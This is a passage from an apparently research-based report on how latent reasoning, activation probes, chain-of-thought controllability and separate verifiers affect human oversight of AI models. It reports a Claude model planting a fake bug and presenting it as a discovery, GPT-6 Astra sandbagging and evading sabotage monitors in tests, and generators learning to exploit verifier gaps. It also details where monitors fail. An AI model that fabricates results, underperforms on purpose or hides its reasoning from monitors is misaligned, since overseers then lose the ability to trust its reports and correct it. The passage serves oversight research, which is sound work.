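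An experiment with Coconut helps separate the benefit of latent steps from that of extra computation. Hao and colleagues kept the gradual training the same and replaced the continuous thoughts with identical pause tokens, which give the model more positions to compute in but pass no result back to the first layer. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K word problems and on ProsQA, a logic test in which the model must find a path through invented categories.

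| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Pause tokens, same training | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| No extra tokens, same training | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Trained on answers alone | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On the word problems, the model scored 10 points higher when its activations were passed back than when it used pause tokens, though written reasoning still did better. On the logic test, the model did almost as well without continuous thoughts, so nearly all of the gain over written reasoning came from the gradual training.

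That weakens an example in the same paper. Hao and colleagues made a model switch to words after one continuous thought and then after two. After one, it gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a category that led to a dead end. After two, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. They interpret this as a search that keeps several paths open and gradually eliminates the bad ones. If so, the model avoided an error rather than correcting one. A written chain would have had to commit to a path, and an overseer could have seen the dead end.

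### Reading a verdict from activations

Probes like the one Yuan and colleagues used can also predict whether a model's answers are right as it reasons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split chains of thought from six open reasoning models into stretches that each ended in an answer. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. The team trained a probe to predict this mark from the last layer's activations at the end of the stretch.

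Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Most probes scored above 0.7 on new problems from the dataset they were trained on, and the one for a 32-billion-parameter model scored above 0.9 on the AIME. The probes' probabilities were also fairly accurate. The gap between the predicted chance that answers were right and the share that actually were averaged 0.14 or less in every case.

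The probes could partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a stretch of reasoning and peaked at 79%. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 24% of tokens without lowering the model's accuracy. Kang and colleagues used only the question to decide when to stop, which saved a similar amount but lowered accuracy. The two studies used different models and problems, but the comparison suggests that the activations contain useful information about when to stop.

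Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether their answers are right but don't use this information. An overseer could use it to decide which answers to examine, but the probe gives only a probability and doesn't identify the faulty step. Training the probe also requires answers already marked right or wrong, and it may not work on subjects it wasn't trained on. A probe trained on school word problems scored 0.82 on that set, 0.69 on the AIME and 0.56 on logic puzzles, barely above chance. On the AIME, its probabilities were also off by 0.25 on average. Overseers can't easily train a probe for problems whose answers nobody can mark, and those are the problems where they most need help.

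### Turning activations into words

An overseer would learn more from words than from a probability. Hao and colleagues applied the output matrix W to the first continuous thought on word problems, and the highest-scoring tokens often matched intermediate values in the calculation. They give an example but don't report the rate of matches.

The most extensive attempt so far comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied ordinary Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a technique they call the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change in the activations at a given layer would change the last layer, at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer, which they use to convert activations h into a ranking of words:

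lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

The function norm rescales the numbers. The averaging picks out concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, including concepts it isn't about to write.

Opus 4.5 answered 49 directly when asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21 at the top of the ranking in the middle layers, 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end. In another test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", and swapping that pattern for the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The words in the ranking can therefore be steps the model uses, not just associations.

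The lens can also show objections that never reach the text. Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its response by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, for example in a trade-off between animal welfare and cheap food. Right after the forced choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model still argued for the option in 88% of cases. When the forced opening was a factual error, or a choice that plainly didn't fit the person described, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

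In a more serious case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to plant a fake one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. An overseer using the lens would have had a warning slightly earlier than one who read only the text.

The warning would have consisted of isolated words, though. "BUT" doesn't show what the objection was, and "fake" could refer to the planted bug or reflect the model's suspicion that the situation was a test. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The patterns it identifies account for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations.

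Some computation also bypasses these patterns. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They warn that a well-practised form of misconduct might also bypass these patterns. Number words were among the hardest concepts to swap, so the lens may be unreliable for detecting a quick recheck of 17 × 4.

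This technique works even less well on looped models. According to Olszowiec and colleagues, Wang and Reid (2026) found that a Jacobian lens stops working where one Ouro loop meets the next, and works for only about two loops in Huginn. Lu and colleagues (2025) tried other ways to decode Huginn and found no clear latent chain of thought. Any translation into words would also be incomplete if latent reasoning captures kinds of thinking that people can't easily put into words, such as spatial reasoning, as Geiping and colleagues hope it will.

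Developers could instead train latent steps to be readable. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a looped model whose latent steps decode back into the symbols of a known solution. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains a related method, CODI, which trains a model to match its activations at certain steps to those of a model that reasons in writing. Such training could work well for arithmetic, where a reference solution contains intermediate results such as 340 and 68. But an agent's doubt about whether it has permission to act doesn't appear in any reference solution, so this training doesn't teach the model to make that doubt readable.

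### Whether latent states are more faithful than text

Korbak and colleagues see latent reasoning as a threat to oversight because it removes the text that monitors read. Zhu and colleagues argue that this text was often misleading anyway, since models tend to settle on an answer and then write a justification. They say that in Ouro the sequence of latent states produces the answer, so a reading of those states faithfully shows what the model currently represents.

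This argument is partly right. Ouro was trained to predict the next token after every loop, so researchers can read its provisional answers with the model's own output layer. An ordinary model's middle layers were never trained to produce readable predictions. An overseer with access to Ouro's weights could see an answer change from 398 to 408 between loops, even if the text contained only 408.

The evidence for greater faithfulness is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues call a process faithful if it follows a correct procedure and if altering it would change the answer. They write that they can't alter the latent process, so they tested faithfulness indirectly, by asking Ouro whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing and comparing its answers after different numbers of loops. The answers sometimes changed, and probes suggested that the model formed a provisional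 answer early in each loop and could revise it in the next.

This shows that later loops can affect the answer, but a process that made a new guess on each loop would also change its answers. It doesn't show that the revisions were improvements or that the procedure was correct. Researchers can also alter latent states. Olszowiec and colleagues did this with noise in Ouro, and Phan and colleagues did it with the critique vector in ordinary models. The same kind of intervention could test Zhu and colleagues' definition directly.

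Even perfectly accurate readings may not show an overseer why a model changed its answer. If the model moves from 408 to 398 because of the professor's note, the readings will show the loop in which the answer changed, but not that the note caused the change. A written chain of thought might at least have mentioned the professor.

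## How much frontier models can do without writing it down

Researchers can read the activations of Huginn and Ouro, but outsiders can't do this with the largest commercial models. Most public evidence about unwritten reasoning in those models comes from tests of two abilities. No-CoT capability is what a model can do when it answers without writing any reasoning. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, and it rose when researchers compressed gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

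Both abilities limit what an overseer can conclude from a clean chain of thought, one with no sign of anything wrong. Suppose the coding agent that special-cases 17 × 24 writes only about ordinary debugging in its chain of thought. The agent may have come up with the trick in its activations, which takes no-CoT capability. Or it may have needed to write at length to do the job but kept the trick out of the text, which takes control. If tests show that a model can do neither, an overseer has good reason to trust a clean chain.

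Suppose a share p of runs involve misconduct, a share m of those leave a clean chain, and honest runs always leave one. Then

P(misconduct | clean chain) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If p is 1%, a clean chain lowers the chance of misconduct from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000 when m is 5%, but only to about 1 in 250 when m is 40%. Tests of the two abilities give an idea of how high m could go, but they don't measure m itself, which also depends on what the model is inclined to do.

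### What models could control in March 2026

The first large set of controllability results was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase, adding a given word to every sentence, or avoiding certain keywords. In an example from The Decoder, a model has to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in its reasoning. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

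The team tested 13 reasoning models, and all of them did badly. DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest, at 0.1%. OpenAI gives 15.4% as the highest score for any current frontier model, while The Decoder reports 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI may no longer have counted as current. The models followed such instructions much better in their final answers, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%. They evidently understood the instructions and often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking them, as GPT-5.2 did with its forbidden word.

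Larger open models had somewhat more control, although the effect levelled off. Control fell when models reasoned for longer and also during reinforcement learning. The score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned mathematics this way, dropped by more than a factor of ten during training. OpenAI says it doesn't understand why controllability was so low. Perhaps training that rewards only right answers entrenches the style of reasoning that produces them, regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

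Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points. An automated search also found prompts that increased control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

The keyword instructions are the most relevant to self-critique, because leaving out a word is a little like leaving out a doubt. A model that can't keep "chromosome" out of its reasoning will probably struggle to keep out its suspicion that an action is forbidden. The comparison is loose, though, because a genetics problem brings the word up repeatedly, while a doubt may appear only once, in a single sentence. OpenAI acknowledges that models control some features of their reasoning better than others, and that a better test would use models that pursue bad goals on their own.

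### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six months later, and its controllability was far higher. The table combines scores from two sources. The Decoder took the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scores from an earlier system card, and the later scores come from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

| Model | Length of chain | Chains controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
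| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The first two scores aren't comparable with the rest because 10,000 characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens, and control is harder in longer chains. Among the last three, Astra's score is almost four times Sol's and about 36 times GPT-5.5 Thinking's. These figures probably understate the change. Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol for the same problem, so its 1,000-token chains tend to come from harder problems, where models have less control.

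Astra's reasoning is also less useful to monitors than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, even when the monitor could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning. The decline was largest in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, while in some other tests Astra was about as easy to monitor as Sol.

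In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and infers from this that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that take little reasoning.

That inference is weaker than it seems because, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledged, the written part of an attack can pass for routine engineering. A model could therefore evade oversight on some tasks that require a lot of written reasoning, as long as the incriminating part is short enough to work out without writing it down.

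### Thirty minutes of mathematics in the activations

The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without any written reasoning, has a time horizon of about 30 minutes on mathematics, meaning it solves about half of the problems that would take a skilled person that long. A rough extrapolation from Astra's general ability would have put the figure between 5 and 9 minutes.

AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate. If the test problems or similar ones were in Astra's training data, the model could have reproduced some memorized answers instead of working them out. AISI also had little time and couldn't finish testing how easily monitors can follow Astra when it acts as an agent. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

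Much weaker models could already make short checks, such as redoing 17 × 4, without writing them down. If AISI's estimate is even roughly right, the concern also applies to checks that an overseer might have expected to find in writing, such as whether a step in a proof follows or whether a change to a program breaks another part of it. Skill at mathematics may not carry over to such checks, and a model that can make them silently may still write them down.

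OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted by thezvi, states that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that also saw the model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Anthropic's models had far higher controllability than OpenAI's until Astra caught up, and Anthropic's larger Mythos models usually score higher than its Opus models. Later models don't always score higher, since Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1 on the default version of the test. One suggested cause of Anthropic's high scores is that it accidentally exposed reasoning to the reward function, but the cases Redwood Research described involve later models than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a high score. AISI's no-CoT comparison covers only GPT models, so it doesn't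 show how Claude or Google's Gemini would do.

### Why Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra being more capable. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher there, said it came from a jump in intelligence, and not from direct training pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture. He had found that controllability correlated strongly with capability without a chain of thought across several generations of models.

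That correlation makes sense, because a model that needs its chain of thought to work out an answer is limited in what it can write there. If it can work out the answer in its activations, it can follow instructions about the text more freely, and avoiding the word "chromosome" becomes easy.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a fuller account in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the company's research blog. He wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Like Korbak, he pointed to models that can do more without writing it down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. He also wrote that the way people use models has changed, so that an agent's reasoning now mixes with its tool use and its messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary between the text they train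 and the reasoning they try to leave alone.

Critics objected that the drop was too large for this explanation. Astra's monitorability was well below the trend, and apparently nobody had predicted a decline of that size. OpenAI's March study had also found that reinforcement learning reduced control, yet Korbak reported that control had increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. The critics concluded that something else must have changed. Possible causes include unnoticed pressure on the reasoning, and training data that now contains many descriptions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought.

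Of the candidates, recurrent depth drew the most attention. In this design, a model loops through the same layers several times before producing each token. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra uses it. Greenblatt, who had led the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, responded that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He mainly feared that developers would keep adding loops until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations.

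Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some critics were relieved, because a factor of two is small compared with the increases possible in looped models such as Huginn. In the earlier example of a task with 1,000 dependent steps, doubling the model's layers from 80 to 160 would cut the minimum number of written tokens from 12 to 6.

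The reply leaves some room for doubt, because Astra's decline is relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, not GPT-4. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had double GPT-4's depth, both would fit Pachocki's description, yet Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Nothing suggests that this extreme case is the real one, and publishing both models' depths would rule it out.

Depth also sets only an upper limit on how many steps a model can do without writing them down. Two models with the same number of layers can differ greatly in how many useful steps they have learned to fit into those layers, so no-CoT capability could rise a lot without a change in architecture. The strongest test would be to run the same model with different numbers of loops and see how its no-CoT capability and monitorability change.

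### Four influences on monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, provides more systematic evidence. It examines how pretraining (the initial training on text), architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models affect monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the paper covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The study measures monitorability indirectly, through no-CoT capability and CoT controllability.

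They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. For a text of N tokens that the model hasn't trained on,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log P(each token | the tokens before it)

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity is e raised to the power of each figure, and the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

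OpenAI found that lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without a chain of thought. A likely reason is that people often write down conclusions and leave out the working. If a web page contains "17 × 24 = 408" without the working, a model can predict 408 only by recalling it or by multiplying before it writes the next token. As a model gets better at predicting such text, it also gets better at reasoning silently.

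In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also argues that base-model perplexity is strongly correlated with the finished model's no-CoT capability, and that changes in architecture can add to that capability. The post calls on all the leading developers to publish how perplexity and no-CoT capability are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

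Perplexity is an imperfect measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that it covers only pretraining, and that scores also depend on the training data and how a developer divides text into tokens. This makes scores hard to compare between companies. On OpenAI's chart, perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards. That timing roughly fits the capability explanation, because controllability was still close to zero in GPT-5.4 and rose steeply afterwards. But OpenAI was also changing its reinforcement learning in that period, so we can't tell from the timing whether capability or the training changes explain the rise.

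The other findings complicate the capability explanation. OpenAI reports that some architectural changes also improve no-CoT reasoning. This is the mechanism critics of recurrent depth had in mind, but the study's summary doesn't attribute a share of Astra's decline to it. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability.

The result on reinforcement learning and the March study can both be true, though they appear to conflict. The model whose control collapsed in the March study was small and trained only on mathematics. Developers train frontier models on a much wider range of work, including long tasks in which an agent has to follow instructions and communicate, and a habit of following instructions may spread to the reasoning. Model-generated data could have a similar effect, because a model that learns from another model's chains of thought learns to write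 a given kind of reasoning, much as it learns to write an answer.

The remedy depends on which of these influences contributed most. Developers could change their reinforcement learning, filter out some model-generated data, or use fewer loops. If the main cause is better prediction, the only obvious remedy is to stop improving the base model. OpenAI's explanation is therefore the more pessimistic one, although it implies that the company made no mistake.

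### Why the measures are only proxies

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. High controllability shows that a model can change how it reasons when a user asks it to, but not that it would hide something on its own initiative or could do so while carrying out a difficult plan. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

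Low controllability doesn't guarantee safety either. OpenAI noted in March that monitorability could still fall for other reasons, such as direct training pressure on the reasoning, as happened with Baker and colleagues' coding agent.

No-CoT capability has a similar weakness as a proxy, because it doesn't measure how much of its reasoning a model tends to write out. A model that can solve a 30-minute problem without writing may still write out its reasoning whenever it has the chance, and an overseer would then lose nothing.

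### Who would pay for readable reasoning

Developers can sometimes regain monitorability by using a smaller model with a longer chain of thought. OpenAI found in earlier work that such a model can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain of thought, according to Inc. Russia. But the longer reasoning takes more computation and time, so a company that answers millions of requests has a strong reason to choose the larger model, especially if its competitors do.

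Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race among developers towards models that nobody can monitor. In *An Alien Mind* he calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination, including mandatory safety requirements that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* reports that Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang have publicly appealed to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring. Korbak and Balesni also led the 2025 paper that made the case for it. OpenAI dismissed all three, and says it did so because they broke company policy and shared sensitive information with an outside AI safety organisation, not because they had raised safety concerns.

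OpenAI agrees that monitoring a model's chain of thought is worth preserving. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this a core goal of the company's research, but OpenAI also wants ways to audit models without relying on it. The company has promised not to accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

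## Separate verifiers for correctness

If a model's own reasoning is getting harder to monitor, an overseer can fall back on a check that runs outside it. Developers still use such checks, although the second premise implies that they are becoming unnecessary because reasoning models now check their own work. Google's Jules and OpenAI's Codex send code through a separate reviewer, and some of the strongest mathematics systems pair a reasoning model with a verifier, a model or program that judges whether a piece of work is correct.

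### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix a weakness in the training that produced R1, which rewarded correct final answers. A flawed derivation that happens to reach the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one, and many proofs have no final answer to check. Models trained this way often judged invalid proofs to be valid, even when the flaws were obvious.

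DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier. It receives a problem, a proof and a marking guide, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians had already scored a sample of proofs. Leaving format aside, the verifier earned

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This rule has a loophole. If the expert gave 0.5, a verifier that also gives 0.5 earns the full reward, even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. The team closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a second model that reads the criticism and rates whether the faults are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average quality rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and its scores stayed just as accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied those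 quality ratings, so they partly measure how well the verifier had learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly.

The team then trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws, though it could repair flaws that someone else pointed out.

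To change this, they made the generator add a labelled self-evaluation to each proof and rewarded it for accuracy:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of self-evaluation

If the verifier scores a proof 0, the model can earn up to 0.24 by identifying the fatal error in its self-evaluation and also scoring the proof 0, but it earns nothing by claiming the proof is perfect. If the proof deserves 0.5, the model can earn up to 0.62 by giving it that score and up to 0.50 by giving it a 1. Within a single call, the trained model writes a critique under its own heading and ends it with a score. What overseers lose when critique moves inside a single call therefore depends partly on what developers reward.

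For the hardest problems, a program runs the trained model in a loop:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the same problem and 64 assessments of each, 4,096 in all.
2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its assessments, preferring those that report faults.
3. The model writes a new proof from each pair, and the new proofs join the pool.
4. The program stops when a proof passes all 64 of its assessments, or after 16 rounds.

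With this loop, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. When the model failed to solve a problem, its assessments usually identified the real faults.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from the checking. In a simpler test on 31 olympiad problems, proofs improved substantially as the model went through more rounds of self-assessment and revision, but Shao and colleagues graded the proofs with their own verifier. They also don't report how well the model does with the same computation spent on unchecked attempts. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes another verify-and-revise pipeline that solved five of the same six olympiad problems with Gemini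 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, well above what those models achieved without it.

### Aletheia

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, applies the same idea to research problems. A generator proposes a solution and a verifier checks it for flaws. If the verifier finds none, Aletheia outputs the solution. If the flaws are minor, a reviser fixes them and sends the solution back to the verifier. If there is a critical flaw, the generator starts again. All three parts run on the same model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*. Aletheia can also report that it has found no solution.

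*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) compares Aletheia with Deep Think alone. On PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored roughly 46%, while Deep Think peaked at about 38% with more computation. On olympiad problems, both scored around 90%. Aletheia can also search the web, which Deep Think may not have done in this comparison, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the verifier.

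In February 2026, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*) tested two versions of the system on FirstProof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research. On the same six problems, both versions produced solutions that passed the verifier, and neither offered a solution to the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted judged at least one solution correct. Leaving the other four unanswered was almost as useful to an overseer as the solutions, because nobody had to spend days refuting a bad proof.

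But three of the 12 solutions were unacceptable. One misread a definition, one lacked essential detail, and one was critically flawed. The flawed proof used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, without establishing the finiteness conditions the rule requires.

All three unacceptable solutions had also passed a further check, in which Gemini 3 Deep Think had to review each solution line by line and label it correct, fixable or wrong. It labelled two of them correct and the flawed proof fixable, but the flaw remained after the repair. The check did reject a bad solution to a seventh problem.

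The loop may make such mistakes more likely. The problem with the flawed proof took about ten times as much computation as any the team had seen before, partly because solutions needed more attempts to pass the verifier. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 20% of flawed proofs, and the generator can produce only flawed ones. After five attempts, the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

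Requiring 64 approvals, as DeepSeek does, protects against this only if the verifier's mistakes are random. In that case, a flaw that each assessment has a 90% chance of missing has about a 0.1% chance of getting past all 64. But if the verifier misses the flaw because it hasn't learned the rule that the proof breaks, 64 approvals are no stronger evidence than one.

### Familiar errors in a fresh context

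A verifier's approval is stronger evidence of correctness when the verifier is more independent of the author. It can be more independent by starting from a fresh context, being a different model, having different training, or having information that the author lacked.

A fresh context requires the fewest resources of these options. *Cross-Context Review* found that it helps, but the reviewer has the same weights as the model that wrote the answer, so it keeps that model's weaknesses. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer medical questions about images. The models then each judged their own answers in a fresh context and accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

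To test whether these models would accept almost any answer, the team had each one judge the wrong answers of all six without telling it who had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each model's errors were. All six verifiers still accepted their own errors more readily than the other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

The odds of acceptance are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. If a verifier accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For its own wrong answers, the lowest and highest ratios give

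0.25 × 2.32 = 0.58, and 0.58 / 1.58 ≈ 37%

0.25 × 8.53 = 2.13, and 2.13 / 3.13 ≈ 68%

Some of this is a general preference for their own answers, whether right or wrong. But averaged over the six models, that preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones, so a preference for a familiar style can't explain all of it. The difference varied widely between models, from 26 points stronger for wrong answers to 7 points weaker.

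Hiding the old answer didn't solve the problem either. When a model had to answer the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Asking a narrower question worked better. MirageCheck has the model answer again without seeing its first answer and, if the two answers differ, write a neutral question about the visual detail that separates them. A fresh call answers that question from the image alone, and a final call decides which of the two answers the observation supports. MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative tested.

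Even so, its success rates on right and wrong answers averaged only 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. All six models are small, and they accepted far more errors on medical images than on everyday ones, so the figures may overstate the problem for stronger models and other subjects.

Weak checks can also lower accuracy when a program feeds them back to the model. Over five rounds of checking and revising, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-verification, much as Huang and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. With MirageCheck, accuracy stayed at about 41%, so a better check stopped the decline but hardly corrected anything.

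### Different models and different training

The pattern is less clear for stronger models and hard mathematics. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians spend more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and each model then judged all 200.

Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may just be hard to spot. GPT-5 did better on its own solutions. *Hard2Verify* doesn't adjust for differences in how hard errors are to spot, so it can't show how much of Gemini's difficulty came from judging its own work, the weakness that Jin and colleagues found.

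The results show that a different model is no use as a verifier if it can't find the errors. Weak verifiers approved nearly every step. GPT-4.1's two summary scores imply that it approved about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught roughly 44% of the wrong steps. GPT-5 was the best of the 29 verifiers tested, and its success rates on correct and wrong steps averaged 86.5%. If a developer had GPT-4.1 check GPT-5's proofs, the verifier would be independent but would miss most of the errors that GPT-5 could have found in its own work.

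A verifier doesn't have to be better at math than the model that wrote the solution, though. On most problems, all three models were more accurate at judging their steps than at writing them. A separate check could therefore help even when no stronger model exists.

How a verifier is trained may matter more than whether it comes from a different model family than the generator. DeepSeek's generator and verifier came from the same family, yet the verifier caught flaws that the generator had passed, because the team had trained it on graded proofs. Chen and colleagues' small models likewise became better judges when their reward depended on judging.

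Training can also make the verifier less independent of the generator. DeepSeek's generator starts each round of training as a copy of the verifier, then learns to write proofs that the verifier approves. If the verifier overlooks a certain kind of gap, proofs with that gap get full marks, and the generator learns to leave it in. DeepSeek guarded against this by retraining the verifier on the generator's newest proofs. A program labelled these proofs by collecting many assessments of each and having the meta-verifier confirm the faults they listed. In the last two rounds, this program replaced human labelling entirely. It can catch a fault that only a few assessments include, but not one that they all omit.

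### Information the author lacked

A verifier with outside information can correct an error that the model that made it would repeat every time. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* with four models and more than 500 prompts about compounds and materials. A program picked out checkable claims, such as molecular formulas, and compared them with databases and physical laws. If a claim failed, the program gave the model the correct value and prompted it to answer again.

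Among answers that gave a formula, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. When the models criticised their own answers without tools, error rates for formulas and crystal structures changed by at most one percentage point. The error rate for formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) rose from 31% to 38%, because self-criticism spoiled 55 right answers and fixed only 35 wrong ones. Having the model write its own verification questions and answer them separately, also without tools, didn't close the gap either.

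Polat and colleagues break the result into its causes. If e is the original error rate, d the share of errors that the program detects during the run, and r the share of those that the model then repairs, the remaining error rate is roughly

e × (1 − d × r)

plus a small term for right answers that a false alarm spoils. For formulas, 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) ≈ 4.5%, close to the 4% they measured. Repair was easy for every kind of claim, at 80% to 97%, so the benefit depended on detection. For formation energies the program detected only 19% of errors, and the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%.

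The team then added a detector that flagged a formation energy when repeated answers disagreed. It caught about 95% of the errors where the program could extract a value, but accuracy didn't improve because the detector couldn't supply the correct value. It wouldn't have helped an overseer much either, since it also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers.

Two results limit how far this evidence generalizes. The gain on formulas came almost entirely from two open models, whose error rates fell from 46% to 1% and from 20% to 2%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 already made few errors and didn't improve significantly. A database can also be the wrong standard. A simple check of band gaps, an electrical property of materials, flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values that differed from the database's calculated ones.

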